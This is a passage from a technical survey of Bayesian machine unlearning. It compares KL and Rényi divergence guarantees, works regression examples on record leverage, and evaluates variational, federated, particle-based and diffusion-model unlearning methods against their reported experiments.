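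The inequality works much better on ordinary guesses. For 0.126 nats it gives a total variation distance of at most 0.25, so an observer who starts with even odds and sees one draw guesses correctly at most 62.5 per cent of the time. The true figure was about 60 per cent. The inequality is weak when a bound on typical success has to be converted into a bound on events with a probability of one in 100,000.

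Pinsker's inequality also does not involve ε, so a looser threshold can suffice. Grouping outputs by whether they fall inside a set S cannot increase the KL divergence, so the threshold is the smallest KL divergence between two biased coins that violate the definition. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, that minimum is about 9 × 10⁻⁶ nats, and any smaller KL(P‖Q) guarantees (1, 0.00001)-unlearning. This threshold is far looser than 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ but still about 14,000 times smaller than 0.126. Without further information about the two distributions, guaranteeing unlearning requires a KL divergence about as small as δ.

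### The two directions and the observer's two errors

Suppose that the retrained distribution Q puts 1 per cent of its mass in a region where the unlearned distribution P has none, and that the two have the same shape everywhere else. Then KL(P‖Q) = −log 0.99, or about 0.01 nats, while KL(Q‖P) is infinite. Using a higher-order Rényi divergence in the same direction as KL(P‖Q) does not help. Van Erven and Harremoës show that when P is Q cut down to a region and rescaled, the Rényi divergence of P from Q has the same value at every order, here about 0.01. Variational inference risks such gaps because it tends to produce distributions that are too narrow.

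An observer who has to label a model "unlearned" or "retrained" can make two errors. A false accusation labels a retrained model "unlearned", and a missed detection labels an unlearned model "retrained". Let a be the rate of false accusations among retrained models and b the rate of missed detections among unlearned ones. Grouping outputs by the observer's verdict gives

KL(P‖Q) ≥ (1 − b) log((1 − b)/a) + b log(b/(1 − a))

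If a falls to zero while b stays below 1, the right side grows without limit. A finite KL(P‖Q) therefore rules out an observer who catches some unlearned models and never accuses a retrained one, but it allows b = 0, where the right side is only log(1/a). In the example, an observer with b = 0 answers "retrained" after seeing an output from the missing region and "unlearned" otherwise. This observer falsely accuses 99 per cent of retrained models but is always right when answering "retrained". The inequality for KL(Q‖P) is the same with a and b exchanged, so a finite KL(Q‖P) rules out this second observer.

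The second observer can do harm because, if some outputs prove that the operator retrained, their absence suggests that it did not. If 500 independent releases all avoid the missing region, the odds of "unlearned" rise by a factor of 0.99⁻⁵⁰⁰, or about 150. For the person who requested deletion, evidence that a record still influences the model is surely worse than proof of retraining, and KL(P‖Q) is the direction that limits such evidence on average. Chien and colleagues object to the definition in *Forget Unlearning* partly because it bounds a Rényi divergence in only one direction. The same objection applies to KL-certified unlearning and to the known bound for methods that move MCMC samples.

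### Deleting a high-leverage record

The distributions so far were invented for the purpose. Linear regression produces a similar problem unaided, even with normal noise of known variance.

In a simple example, the model is y = θx + noise, with noise variance 1 and a flat prior on the slope θ. The data are six records at x = 1 and one at x = 3, and the record at x = 3 is deleted. The posterior variance of the slope is one over the sum of the squared inputs, so it is 1/15 before the deletion and 1/6 after. The deleted record's leverage is its share of the original sum, h = 9/15 = 0.6. All seven records lie exactly on the line y = 2x, so the deleted record is as unsurprising as possible and both posteriors are centred on 2.

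Suppose the operator ignores the request to delete the record at x = 3. For a record with no residual, the closed form for normal distributions reduces to

KL(full‖retrained) = ½ [−h − log(1 − h)]

KL(retrained‖full) = ½ [h/(1 − h) + log(1 − h)]

which gives 0.158 and 0.292 nats. Both are finite for any leverage below 1. The higher orders behave differently. At a distance t from the centre, the retrained density exceeds the full density by a factor of about 0.63 · exp(4.5t²), which has no upper limit. The Rényi divergence of order α averages this factor, raised to the power α − 1, over draws from the retrained posterior, whose own density falls like exp(−3t²). The average is finite only if 4.5(α − 1) is less than 3, or α < 5/3.

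The general rule follows from a formula in van Erven and Harremoës for the divergence between two normal distributions with variances v₁ and v₂, which is valid only when (1 − α)v₁ + αv₂ is positive. Along the direction that the deleted record informs, the retrained variance is 1/(1 − h) times the full variance, so the condition becomes αh < 1. The divergence of the retrained posterior from the full one is infinite once α reaches 1/h. A non-zero residual shifts the centres apart and increases the finite values, but neither the residual nor additional parameters change this threshold. With h = 0.6, the divergence is 0.29 at order 1, 0.93 at order 1.5 and 1.46 at order 1.6, and it is infinite from order 1.67 upwards.

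When the Rényi divergence is infinite at some order, the usual conversion to an (ε, δ) bound fails at that order, but a bound may still exist. *Revisiting differentially private linear regression* (2018) restates a theorem that gives a finite ε for one posterior draw at every δ above zero, and this bound grows with the leverage and the residual. The ε can still be large. In the example, a slope more than 1 away from the centre occurs in 1.4 per cent of draws from the retrained posterior but only 0.011 per cent of draws from the full one. With δ = 0.00001, the smallest ε that covers both directions is about 13.4, nearly as bad as in the rare-event case. A single draw can be strong evidence for "retrained", but it can raise the odds of "unlearned" by a factor of at most 1.6.

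High leverage is not confined to small examples. With a flat prior, the leverages in a linear regression add up to the number of parameters, so a model with 60 parameters and 100 records has an average leverage of 0.6. An informative prior lowers it. Batches of deletions can cross the threshold even if no single record does. Epifani, MacEachern and Peruggia (2008), in *Case-deletion importance sampling estimators*, found the same threshold while studying the weights that convert draws from the full posterior into estimates for the retrained one, whose variance is infinite when the leverage exceeds one half. For a group of records, they replace h with the largest eigenvalue of the group's leverage matrix. Two identical records with a leverage of 0.3 each therefore count as one record with a leverage of 0.6. (Their model also treats the noise variance as unknown, which adds conditions on the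 residuals and the number of records.)

Theorems on the privacy of posterior sampling have to account for leverage. *Can Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics Provide Differential Privacy for Deep Learning?* (2021) proves a Rényi guarantee of order ν for one posterior draw in a regression with a single input, but only if the number of records is more than 1 + ν times the squared ratio of the largest allowed input to the smallest. This condition and a second one on the noise keep any one record from dominating the fit. Wang (2017), in *Per-instance Differential Privacy*, measures the privacy loss for one person in one fixed dataset and finds good protection when the data are well conditioned. Over all datasets, however, releasing one posterior draw cannot keep a constant ε without losing statistical efficiency. To address this, Wang proposes a variant that adjusts the strength of the regularisation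 to the data.

### What KL privacy measures well

KL privacy is an average, as its proponents recognise, and it has serious uses. For algorithms that release one draw from a posterior, Wang and colleagues prove that the expected KL divergence from replacing a random record equals the expected generalisation gap, which is how much worse the model does on new data than on its training data. For a model that estimates the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1 from 100 draws, using a flat prior, both equal 0.01 nats. Replacing a record of value 5 with a 0 in the same model gives a divergence of 0.125 nats. The average describes overfitting well, but it averages over the differences between people that matter when one of them requests deletion.

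Wang and colleagues defend using the average loss on practical grounds. They argue that differential privacy may give a useless ε because of strange datasets that almost never occur, and that a data holder would still want to know how well a typical person is protected. In their two simulations, a noisy mean and a one-dimensional regression, the average loss was orders of magnitude smaller than the worst-case loss. The argument is reasonable for describing a system's usual behaviour, but weaker for unlearning, because the people who ask for deletion may not be typical.

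Limiting the KL divergence also reduces accuracy less than (ε, δ)-differential privacy does. Barber and Duchi estimate the mean of n records in d dimensions by clipping large values and adding Gaussian noise. For bounded records, a KL limit of κ adds a term of order d/(n²κ) to the squared error, compared with d·log(1/δ)/(n²ε²) for (ε, δ)-differential privacy. Here κ corresponds to ε², because the KL divergence between two shifted normal distributions grows with the square of the shift. The two terms depend on d and n in the same way, but the KL term is smaller by a factor of log(1/δ), or about 11.5 when δ = 0.00001.

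### When a KL bound is enough

In one important case, the KL divergence determines all the higher orders. If P and Q are normal with the same covariance, the Rényi divergence of order α is exactly α times the KL divergence, in both directions. Mironov gives the one-dimensional formula, αμ²/(2σ²) for a shift of μ and a standard deviation of σ. Putting it into the conversion to (ε, δ) and choosing the best α gives

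ε = KL + 2√(KL · log(1/δ))

A KL divergence of 0.02 nats is then enough for (1, 0.00001)-unlearning. Without knowledge of the distributions, the threshold for the same ε and δ was about 9 × 10⁻⁶ nats, so knowing their shape raises it by a factor of about 2,200.

The worked example with 100 records comes close to this case, because the deleted record has a leverage of only 0.01. Its two Rényi divergences at order 10 were 1.16 and 1.40, on either side of 1.26, which is ten times the KL divergence. A KL figure may therefore be a fair guide to privacy for a regular model with many records and few parameters. An operator can rely on the formula if they have a bound on how far the parameters can lie from the retrained ones and release them with Gaussian noise of a fixed covariance, but believing that the two posteriors are roughly normal is not enough.

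Small departures from normality can invalidate the formula. Mironov notes that KL divergence can be finite when the Rényi divergence of every higher order is infinite. This would happen in the worked example if the noise variance were unknown and an unlearning method returned a normal distribution with exactly the right mean and variance. Under the usual flat priors, the retrained posterior of the mean would follow Student's t distribution with 98 degrees of freedom, whose tails are heavier than those of any normal distribution. KL would be below 0.0001 nats in both directions, but every Rényi divergence of retrained from unlearned above order 1 would be infinite. The infinite values exaggerate the danger here, because the log-ratio exceeds 0.74 only on outputs whose total probability is 0.00001.

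| Case | KL(unlearned‖retrained) | KL(retrained‖unlearned) | Order-2 Rényi, larger direction | Smallest ε at δ = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two normals with equal variance | 0.0128 | 0.0128 | 0.026 | 0.57 |
| Rare revealing output | 0.0128 | 0.0010 | 6.9 | 13.8 |
| 1 per cent of the mass missing | 0.010 | Infinite | Infinite | None |
| Leverage 0.6, request ignored | 0.158 | 0.292 | Infinite | 13.4 |
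| Normal in place of Student's t | Below 0.0001 | Below 0.0001 | Infinite | At most 0.74 |

The first two rows have the same KL(unlearned‖retrained), but the ε they need differs by a factor of 24.

A KL bound on the released parameters also applies to anything an outsider computes from them, as Nguyen and colleagues proved for predictions. In *The Unseen Threat*, Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026) describe a form of certification that compares only measurements of the two models, such as accuracy, the result of a test for training-set membership or the time needed to relearn the deleted records. It requires KL(unlearned‖retrained) to be small for each measurement. They call this more practical than comparing full distributions over models, which is surely true for a large network. But the KL divergence of each measurement is still an average. A measurement that reports only whether the rare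 event occurred still has a divergence of 0.0128 nats, which would pass a limit of 0.02.

Bounding the log-ratio itself does ensure privacy. When an operator ignores a deletion request, P/Q is the likelihood of the deleted record divided by the average of that likelihood over the retrained posterior. If the record's log-likelihood varies by at most w over the allowed parameters, the log-ratio lies between −w and w, so leaving the model unchanged satisfies (w, 0)-unlearning for that record. Wang and colleagues cite the matching result for differential privacy, which is that one posterior draw is 4B-differentially private if the loss on every record is at most B in absolute value. The factor is 4 rather than 2 because replacing a record means deleting one and adding another.

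Under a normal model, a record's log-likelihood can vary without limit unless the operator imposes one. In the regression with leverage 0.6, suppose the prior allows only slopes between 1 and 3. The log-likelihood of the deleted record then varies by at most 4.5, and the actual log-ratio never exceeds 4.06. This protection is still weak, but the divergence is now finite instead of infinite, and no δ is needed. A guarantee for everyone would also require the operator to limit the records' values and to set both limits before looking at the data, since a range centred on the fitted slope would depend on the deleted record.

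## Variational unlearning

Variational unlearning uses variational inference to find the distribution, within a chosen family, that minimizes KL(unlearned‖retrained). Operators cannot calculate this divergence because it depends on the retrained posterior, which they are trying to avoid computing. Nguyen and colleagues found a substitute objective that is minimized by the same distribution and requires only the full posterior and the erased data.

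### The evidence upper bound

The derivation starts from the deletion rule with its constant written out:

p(θ|Dr) = p(θ|D) p(De|Dr) / p(De|θ)

Here p(De|Dr) is the probability that a model trained on the retained data gives to the erased data. It is a single number that does not depend on θ. Let q be any candidate for the unlearned distribution. Taking logarithms, subtracting both sides from log q(θ) and averaging over q gives

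KL(q‖retrained) = E_q[log p(De|θ)] + KL(q‖full) − log p(De|Dr)

Nguyen and colleagues call the first two terms on the right the evidence upper bound, or EUBO:

U(q) = E_q[log p(De|θ)] + KL(q‖full)

"Evidence" is the statistical term for the probability a model gives to data. U(q) is called an upper bound because a KL divergence is never negative, so U(q) is never below log p(De|Dr). Since log p(De|Dr) does not depend on q, any q that minimises U also minimises KL(q‖retrained). Retraining by variational inference minimises the same divergence over the same family, so the two procedures have the same optimum, provided that the full posterior is exact.

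The likelihood term, E_q[log p(De|θ)], falls as the parameters make the erased data less probable, so minimising it is a way of forgetting. Minimising it alone would push the parameters towards values that make the erased data extremely improbable, even if that damaged the rest of the model. Nguyen and colleagues call the result catastrophic unlearning, where the model performs considerably worse than a retrained one would. The KL term prevents this by penalising distance from the full posterior, which also reflects the retained data. Earlier methods added a cap on the loss or a separate penalty by hand, whereas Bayes' rule fixes the balance between the terms of the EUBO.

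A result of Bermudez and colleagues gives another way to interpret this balance. Among all distributions q for which KL(q‖full) is no larger than KL(retrained‖full), the retrained posterior fits the erased data worst on average.

Minimising U leaves a divergence from the retrained result of U(q) − log p(De|Dr). Because log p(De|Dr) is normally unknown, an operator can see that U has stopped falling but cannot tell whether the divergence is below a given limit.

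### The EUBO on the example with 100 records

In the example with 100 observations, the full posterior is N(0, 0.01) and the erased record has the value 5. For a candidate N(m, v), the EUBO is

U(m, v) = 50m² − (5 − m)²/2 + 49.5v − ½ log v + constant

Setting the derivative with respect to m to zero gives 99m + 5 = 0, so m = −5/99. Setting the derivative with respect to v to zero gives v = 1/99. This is the retrained posterior, and the calculation used none of the other 99 records.

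With the constant included, U is −13.424 if the operator ignores the request and −13.550 at the minimum. The difference is the 0.126 nats that separate the full posterior from the retrained one. Moving to the minimum lowers the likelihood term by 0.254 and raises the KL term by 0.128.

The result depends on how the terms are weighted. If the operator multiplies the likelihood term by 10, the optimal mean becomes −0.56, the same as if ten records of value 5 had been deleted, although the data contained only one such record. At a weight of 100 or more, U has no minimum and the mean diverges to minus infinity.

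### Starting from a fitted posterior

For most models, the operator has only a fitted approximation to the full posterior, usually from variational inference. Nguyen and colleagues use this approximation in the EUBO in place of the exact posterior. The method's target is then a surrogate, the fitted posterior divided by the likelihood of the erased data. In *Challenges and Pitfalls of Bayesian Unlearning*, Rawat, Requeima and colleagues (2022) point out that this surrogate is not guaranteed to be close to the retrained posterior.

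Nguyen and colleagues identify two sources of error in the fit, both worst at parameter values where the fitted density is low. First, variational fits tend to be too narrow, so their density can be almost zero where the true density is not. Second, the optimiser estimates its objective from random draws from the current fit, which rarely land at such values, so it hardly ever corrects the fit there.

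Dividing by the likelihood of the erased data makes errors in the fitted posterior more serious. The exact full posterior contains that likelihood as a factor, so the division cancels it. The fitted posterior matches the exact one poorly at low densities, so the cancellation fails there. If the erased data are very improbable at some θ, the division multiplies the fitted density by a huge number that nothing offsets.

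The remedy is an adjusted likelihood, which switches unlearning off where the fit is least reliable:

p_adj(De|θ; λ) = p(De|θ) if the fitted density at θ exceeds λ times its maximum, and 1 otherwise

The method divides at every parameter value when λ = 0 and does not unlearn at all when λ = 1. For a normal fit with one parameter, λ = 0.001 restricts unlearning to parameter values within 3.7 standard deviations of the mean. Nguyen and colleagues tested the method on a gamma distribution with an unknown shape parameter, deleting the 5 smallest of 20 observations. The unlearned distribution was close to the result of retraining at λ = 0.001, but at λ = 0 much of its probability moved to very large values of the shape parameter.

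The suitable value of λ depends strongly on the number of parameters, because the threshold applies to their joint density. In a normal distribution with d parameters, a typical draw has a density of about e^(−d/2) times the maximum. This factor is about 0.00005 for 20 parameters and 10⁻¹⁴¹ for 650. A threshold that excludes only extreme parameter values in a small model can therefore disable unlearning entirely in a larger one.

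Rawat and colleagues tested the adjusted likelihood on a neural network with one hidden layer of 50 units, trained on 300 noisy points from a sine wave. They deleted the 200 points in the middle and kept a cluster of 50 on each side. The result was highly sensitive to λ, and in one case the predictions missed one of the retained clusters. Researchers running an experiment can retrain the model and see which λ gives the closest match, but an operator who could retrain would not need an unlearning method.

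### Swapping the arguments

To depend less on λ, Nguyen and colleagues also propose minimising KL(surrogate‖unlearned), with the arguments in the opposite order. (They call this reverse KL, a name that many other papers give to the order used in the EUBO.) Minimising it is equivalent to maximising

E_fitted[log q(θ) / p(De|θ)]

where the average runs over draws from the fitted full posterior. Each draw has a weight of one over the likelihood of the erased data, so parameters that explain those data poorly count for more. In the example with 100 records, a draw at −0.1 counts 2.7 times as much as one at 0.1. If q is normal, the best q has the weighted mean and variance of the draws.

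This objective avoids much of the trouble at low densities because it samples only from the fitted posterior, which rarely produces values there. It also tends to make the unlearned distribution too wide rather than too narrow. However, the method cannot easily shift the distribution to a region where the fitted posterior has little mass. When the erased data were very informative, Nguyen and colleagues found that the result stayed near the fitted full posterior, so the model remained usable but had not unlearned well.

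Swapping the arguments also gives up the direction that limits the average evidence that a record still influences the model. The swapped objective minimizes the other direction, and only with respect to the surrogate.

### Experiments with a known or directly measured divergence

In three of the experiments in *Variational Bayesian Unlearning*, the distributions over parameters are normal, so the divergence between them has a closed form.

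In one example, Nguyen and colleagues constructed a full posterior with two equal components, centred on 0 and 2, and a likelihood for the erased data that removes the component at 2. The retrained posterior is then exactly N(0, 1). Variational inference fitted the full posterior with a normal distribution of mean 1.004 and standard deviation 1.390. Unlearning from this rough fit gave a mean of 0.060 and a standard deviation of 1.000 with the EUBO, and 0.062 and 1.018 with the swapped objective. Both results are close to the target, so unlearning can still work when the fit poorly describes the full posterior's shape.

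The other two experiments measure how far the unlearned posterior is from a variational fit on the retained data, so they do not show how far that fit is from the exact retrained posterior. One is a cubic regression with four coefficients, in which the erased points form a cluster. Its exact posterior is a known normal distribution, but Nguyen and colleagues treated the coefficients as independent so that the fit would be inexact. The other uses about 2 million airline flight records, 100,000 of which they deleted. Its model is a sparse Gaussian process, a distribution over functions summarised by a limited number of values, here 50. The table gives KL(unlearned‖retrained) in nats; the value for the two-component case is calculated from the reported means and standard deviations.

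| Experiment | No unlearning | λ | EUBO | Swapped objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two components | 0.64 | 0 | 0.0018 | 0.0022 |
| Cubic regression | 0.117 | 0.5 | 0.114 | 0.101 |
| | | 0.1 | 0.090 | 0.060 |
| | | 0 | 266.68 | 0.016 |
| Airline flights | 4,344 | 10⁻¹¹ | 2,194 | 418 |
| | | 10⁻¹³ | 1,943 | 367 |
| | | 0 | 2,630 | 455 |

In the cubic regression, the unadjusted EUBO made the divergence more than 2,000 times as large as ignoring the request would have. The swapped objective improved as λ fell and was best with no adjustment. On the flight data, every setting in the table gave a smaller divergence than ignoring the request, and the swapped objective reduced it by roughly 90 per cent.

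### Experiments on predictions

For the other datasets, Nguyen and colleagues calculated the KL divergence between the predictive distributions of the unlearned and retrained models, using 100 parameter draws from each. They averaged it separately over the erased and the retained inputs. The results show when the methods fail, though what such a measurement can establish is a question for testing in general.

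The moon dataset is synthetic and has two crescent-shaped classes, yellow and blue. The model was a sparse Gaussian process with 20 summarising values. When most of the erased points were yellow, the EUBO worked well at λ = 10⁻⁹. At λ = 0, it made the model go beyond forgetting the yellow points and give a high probability of blue in the region where they had been. The swapped objective worked well at λ = 0.

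Nguyen and colleagues then varied how informative the erased points were, measured by how much they had reduced the entropy, or spread, of the posterior. Deleting 20 random points, which had reduced it by only 0.27, caused little trouble for either method. When they deleted 30 or 40 yellow points from one side (1.59 and 2.06), the EUBO failed at λ = 0 but not at λ = 10⁻⁹. When they deleted all 50 yellow points (3.86), neither method did well, although the swapped objective still gave a usable model.

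The banknote experiment used logistic regression with five parameters to separate genuine notes from forgeries, and deleted 412 of the 1,372 records. Because these were chosen at random and the remaining records carried much the same information, predictions before and after retraining differed by only about 0.001 nats. By this measure, ignoring the deletion request was already nearly as good as retraining. With normal distributions over the parameters, the swapped objective only came close to the score for ignoring the request, and the EUBO was much worse at small λ. Both methods unlearned well when they instead represented the posterior with a normalising flow, a neural network that transforms a simple distribution into a more complicated one.

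Nguyen and colleagues tried to make a neural network unlearn 10,000 random images from Fashion-MNIST, a set of 60,000 small images of clothing. Only the 650 weights of the network's last layer had a probability distribution. The other weights stayed fixed during unlearning and retraining, so the comparison cannot detect any influence of the erased images on them. At λ of 10⁻⁹ or more, neither method changed the predictions significantly because, as calculated above, practically every draw has a density far below that threshold when there are 650 parameters. At λ = 0, the swapped objective did better than no unlearning, and the EUBO did worse.

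On 10,000 test images, the model unlearned with the swapped objective made the same prediction as the retrained model 99.34 per cent of the time and the same prediction as the original model 99.22 per cent of the time. These figures do not establish that unlearning brought the model closer to the retrained one. Unlearning changed 78 predictions. Wherever the unlearned model agreed with the original, it also agreed with the retrained model, so 12 of the changed predictions matched the retrained model's and the other 66 matched neither model's. If the original and retrained models agreed on more than 12 of those 66 images, the original model matched the retrained model more often than the unlearned model did.

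### What the divergences say about privacy

The reductions are improvements, but the remaining divergences give no useful privacy bound. For 367 nats, Pinsker's inequality bounds the total variation distance at 13.5, which is uninformative because the distance cannot exceed 1. Even the cubic regression's 0.016 nats is far above the 9 × 10⁻⁶ that guarantees (1, 0.00001)-unlearning for distributions of unknown shape. If the two distributions were normal with the same covariance, 0.016 nats would correspond to an ε of about 0.87, but this value would apply to only one dataset and one request, and the comparison is with a fitted posterior.

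The divergence can be large even when an observer could barely tell the models apart. Suppose the unlearned distribution puts 0.1 per cent of its probability in a region where the retrained one has practically none, and the two are otherwise the same. KL(unlearned‖retrained) can then be arbitrarily large, yet an observer who sees one draw, equally likely to come from either distribution, can identify its source at most 50.05 per cent of the time.

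The normal distributions in the airline experiment allow much less of a mismatch like this. If a shift of the mean accounted for all 367 nats, the shift would be 27 standard deviations, and one draw of the parameters would be enough to identify the unlearned model. If the unlearned distribution were instead too wide in one direction, it would be 27 times too wide, and an observer who saw one draw would guess correctly about 96 per cent of the time.

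### Unlearning as free-energy minimisation

The EUBO has the form of what learning theorists call a free energy, the average loss of a randomised model plus a penalty for its KL divergence from a reference distribution. In ordinary Bayesian learning, the loss is computed on the training data and the reference is the prior. The EUBO instead uses the negative of the loss on the erased data, with the full posterior as the reference.

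Jose and Simeone derive this objective from PAC-Bayesian theory, which bounds a randomised model's expected loss on new data. Their starting point is an inequality that holds for every q at once, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of dataset and request:

E_q[f(θ)] ≤ KL(q‖full) + log(ξ/δ)

The function f can be chosen freely, and ξ is the average of exp(f) over datasets, requests and draws from the full posterior. Let m be the number of erased records and L(θ) the expected loss on a new record, and choose f(θ) = mL(θ) − log p(De|θ). Rearranging then gives

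E_q[L(θ)] ≤ [U(q) + log(ξ/δ)]/m

Minimising the EUBO therefore minimises an upper bound on the unlearned model's loss on new data. Jose and Simeone give a similar justification for the forgetting Lagrangian, an objective others had proposed for neural networks. This Lagrangian adds the loss on the retained data to a KL penalty for differing from a noisy version of the retrained model.

The bound is more useful for explaining the form of the objective than for predicting the loss. In an ordinary PAC-Bayesian bound, f is the difference between the loss on new data and the loss on the training data, and this difference is usually small. Here −log p(De|θ) is the total loss on the erased records, so f is a sum of two losses. If the full model has an average loss of 0.3 nats on both new and erased records, the term log(ξ)/m is at least 0.6 nats and could be much larger. Jose and Simeone do not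 bound ξ, since they use the theorem to justify the criterion.

### Deletion across a network

In federated learning, several parties, or agents, train a shared model without exchanging their data. Gong, Simeone and Kang (2021), in *Bayesian Variational Federated Learning and Unlearning in Decentralized Networks*, adapt the free-energy approach to a network without a central server. They write the shared posterior as a product of the prior and one factor per agent:

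q(θ) = p(θ) t₁(θ) t₂(θ) ⋯ t_K(θ)

Each agent k keeps a factor t_k that approximates the likelihood of its data. The current posterior passes from neighbour to neighbour along a random path. Each agent that receives it removes its old factor, refits the factor to its data and sends the updated posterior to the next agent.

This bookkeeping makes deletion simple. If all the factors belong to the same exponential family, such as the normal or beta distributions, multiplying them means adding their parameters. A departing agent subtracts its own parameters the next time the posterior reaches it. With 10 fully connected agents, this takes 9.1 steps on average, while retraining takes about 22 steps to visit the nine remaining agents.

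In a conjugate model, subtracting the departing agent's factor is the same as the exact subtraction of sufficient statistics described earlier. In other models, each agent fits its factor while the other factors are present, so the remaining factors can still reflect the departed agent's data. Gong and colleagues tested a non-conjugate model with 10 agents, using exponentially distributed data and a beta prior. As soon as the departing agent subtracted its factor, the KL divergence from the true retrained posterior fell to about the level that retraining reached. That is encouraging for a single-parameter model, but they prove no bound for this case.

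### Particles instead of a formula

A normal distribution cannot describe a posterior with several peaks, whichever objective the operator minimises. *Forget-SVGD* (Gong, Simeone and colleagues, 2021) instead represents the posterior with a set of parameter values, called particles. Stein variational gradient descent (SVGD) moves the particles towards regions of high density while a repulsive force keeps them from collapsing onto one point. To unlearn, an agent reverses the sign of its loss and moves the shared particles with the same kind of update. The update requires a density, which the agent estimates by placing a small normal distribution around each particle and averaging them, and this adds another approximation.

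In a test with two agents and 500 particles, the correct posterior after deleting one agent's data had two peaks, and the particles matched it more closely than a single normal distribution could. In a second test, five agents each held 100 images of handwritten digits from two of the ten classes, and the agent with the 2s and 4s was then removed. After about 40 iterations, which took one twenty-fifth as long as retraining, accuracy on 2s and 4s had fallen to nearly zero while accuracy on the other digits held up.

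The digit test measures whether the model lost an ability, not whether its distribution matches the retrained posterior. Only the last layer was Bayesian. Gong and colleagues had trained the layer below it on everyone's images, including the 2s and 4s, and kept it fixed during both unlearning and retraining. *Forget-SVGD* supports its method with experiments but gives no bound on the divergence.

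### Recent theory and generative models

Work from 2026 has better justified the variational objective but has not bounded the error of a fitted posterior. Montcho and colleagues recover the EUBO by restricting their exact deletion problem to a manageable family. They write that a more accurate full posterior "should translate into better approximations", but do not prove how much better. The theorem of Bermudez and colleagues guarantees a divergence of zero when the starting distribution is exact and the optimiser searches all distributions, but variational methods are useful mainly when neither condition holds.

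Montcho and colleagues also develop a version for possibility functions, which give each θ a degree of plausibility between 0 and 1, with a maximum of 1. Its objective is the largest log-ratio between two such functions instead of an average, and they treat both directions. This objective is closer in form to a privacy definition. But a possibility function is not a probability distribution that produces outputs, so a small value of the objective would not amount to (ε, δ)-unlearning.

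*Unlearning in Diffusion models under Data Constraints* (Panda, Varun and colleagues, 2025) applies the variational approach to image generators. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images and generates new ones by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. The method uses only the pretrained model and the images to be forgotten, and its loss has the two parts of the EUBO. One part falls as the model gets worse at removing noise from those images, and the other rises as each weight moves away from its original value. The operator balances the two parts by tuning a setting, γ.

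Panda and colleagues' main theorem gives a lower bound on the KL divergence from the target, but a guarantee would require an upper bound. The problem arises because a diffusion model's exact likelihood takes too much computation to calculate, so they replace it with a lower bound based on the noise-removal errors. This is safe in training, because raising the bound raises the minimum value the likelihood can have. Unlearning aims to lower the likelihood, and the bound can fall a long way without the likelihood changing. The theorem also assumes that the weights have independent normal distributions, but the final method returns a single set of weights.

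Panda and colleagues tested the method by generating 5,000 images before and after unlearning and using a classifier to count those of the unwanted class. For a model trained on handwritten digits, one pass over the erased data reduced the number of 1s by 75 per cent. The Fréchet inception distance, a measure of image quality where lower is better, rose from 5.1 to 14.4. After five passes the 1s had disappeared, but the distance was 219. They attribute this to the forgetting term, which has no lower limit, so further training keeps moving the model away from its original weights. Three competing methods, also without access to the retained data, removed between 15 and 57 per cent of the 1s, with distances of 66 or more. One pass of ordinary training on the retained data did better than any of them, removing 90 per cent at a distance of 5.9.

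## What goes wrong when the starting posterior is approximate

The proof of the evidence upper bound (EUBO) requires the exact full posterior, but operators nearly always start from a fitted approximation. A short calculation shows which errors starting from an approximation leaves uncontrolled.

### Where the error comes from

Write p for the exact full posterior, q for the fitted one, u for the unlearned distribution and ℓ for the likelihood of the erased data, p(De|θ). Dividing p by ℓ gives the retrained posterior. Dividing q by ℓ gives the surrogate p̃, which is the target that the method actually uses:

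retrained = p / (ℓ Z_p), p̃ = q / (ℓ Z_q)

The normalising constants Z_p = ∫ p/ℓ dθ and Z_q = ∫ q/ℓ dθ make each distribution integrate to one. In the ratio of the two distributions ℓ cancels, which leaves p̃/retrained = (q/p)(Z_p/Z_q). Taking logarithms, averaging over u and adding the distance from u to p̃ gives

KL(u‖retrained) = KL(u‖p̃) + E_u[log(q/p)] + log(Z_p/Z_q)

The optimiser reduces only KL(u‖p̃). The term E_u[log(q/p)] measures the error of the original fit at the parameter values where u places most of its probability. The log-ratio of the normalising constants equals −log E[q/p], with the average taken over the retrained posterior. Calculating either term requires more than q and the erased data.

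In the example with 100 observations, suppose the fit has the right mean but a variance of 1/80 instead of 1/100, so that KL(q‖p) is 0.013 nats. Dividing out the record of value 5 gives N(−5/79, 1/79). If the optimiser reaches this target exactly, KL(u‖p̃) is zero, the average log-ratio is 0.055 and the constants contribute −0.033. The total divergence from the exact posterior without the record is 0.022 nats, compared with 0.138 for ignoring the request. Unlearning is clearly worthwhile here, but it leaves an error that the optimiser reports as zero.

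A small KL(q‖p) does not guarantee such a good result, because it averages log(q/p) over q, and unlearning moves u to places where q may have little mass. *Validated Variational Inference via Practical Posterior Error Bounds* (Huggins, Kasprzak and colleagues, 2019) shows how large the error in such places can be even when the divergence is small. In its example, a standard normal is fitted to a Student's t distribution, and KL(q‖p) stays below 0.12 nats while the exact variance becomes arbitrarily many times larger than the fitted one. On real problems, the divergence can easily range from 1 to nearly 500 nats.

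The constants can also account for nearly all of the error. Suppose the exact full posterior p has 99.9 per cent of its mass in region A and 0.1 per cent in region B, and the fit q matches it in A but misses B. KL(q‖p) is only 0.001 nats. Suppose also that the erased records are 10,000 times as likely under any parameters in A as under any in B. Deleting them from the exact posterior moves 91 per cent of the mass to B, but the fit stays the same because q has no mass in B and division cannot add any. KL(u‖retrained) is therefore 2.4 nats, even though the average log-ratio is still 0.001.

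### A regression with no valid target

The constant Z_q can even be infinite, in which case p̃ does not exist. This can happen in linear regression with only two parameters. In one example, the noise has variance 1, and each weight has a normal prior with mean 0 and precision (inverse variance) 0.1. There are two records, the first with input (1, 1) and label 3, and the second with input (0.1, −0.1) and label 0. The operator has to delete the first.

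Each record adds the outer product of its input with itself to the precision matrix, so the exact full posterior has a precision matrix with rows (1.11, 0.99) and (0.99, 1.11). A mean-field fit treats the weights as independent. *The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off* (Margossian and Saul, 2023) proves that the best such fit to a normal distribution has the exact mean and keeps the diagonal of the precision matrix. Each weight therefore has a precision of 1.11 in the fit, and the paper's formula for the divergence gives KL(q‖p) = 0.79 nats.

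To delete the record, the operator subtracts a matrix of ones from the fitted precision. The result has rows (0.11, −1) and (−1, 0.11), with eigenvalues 1.11 and −0.89. A normal distribution needs a positive precision in every direction, but here the precision along (1, 1) is −0.89. The supposed density grows like exp(0.445t²) at a distance t from the centre in that direction, so no constant can normalise it.

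The true retrained posterior is a well-behaved normal distribution centred on zero. Its precision matrix has eigenvalues 0.10 and 0.12, so its standard deviation is about 3 in every direction.

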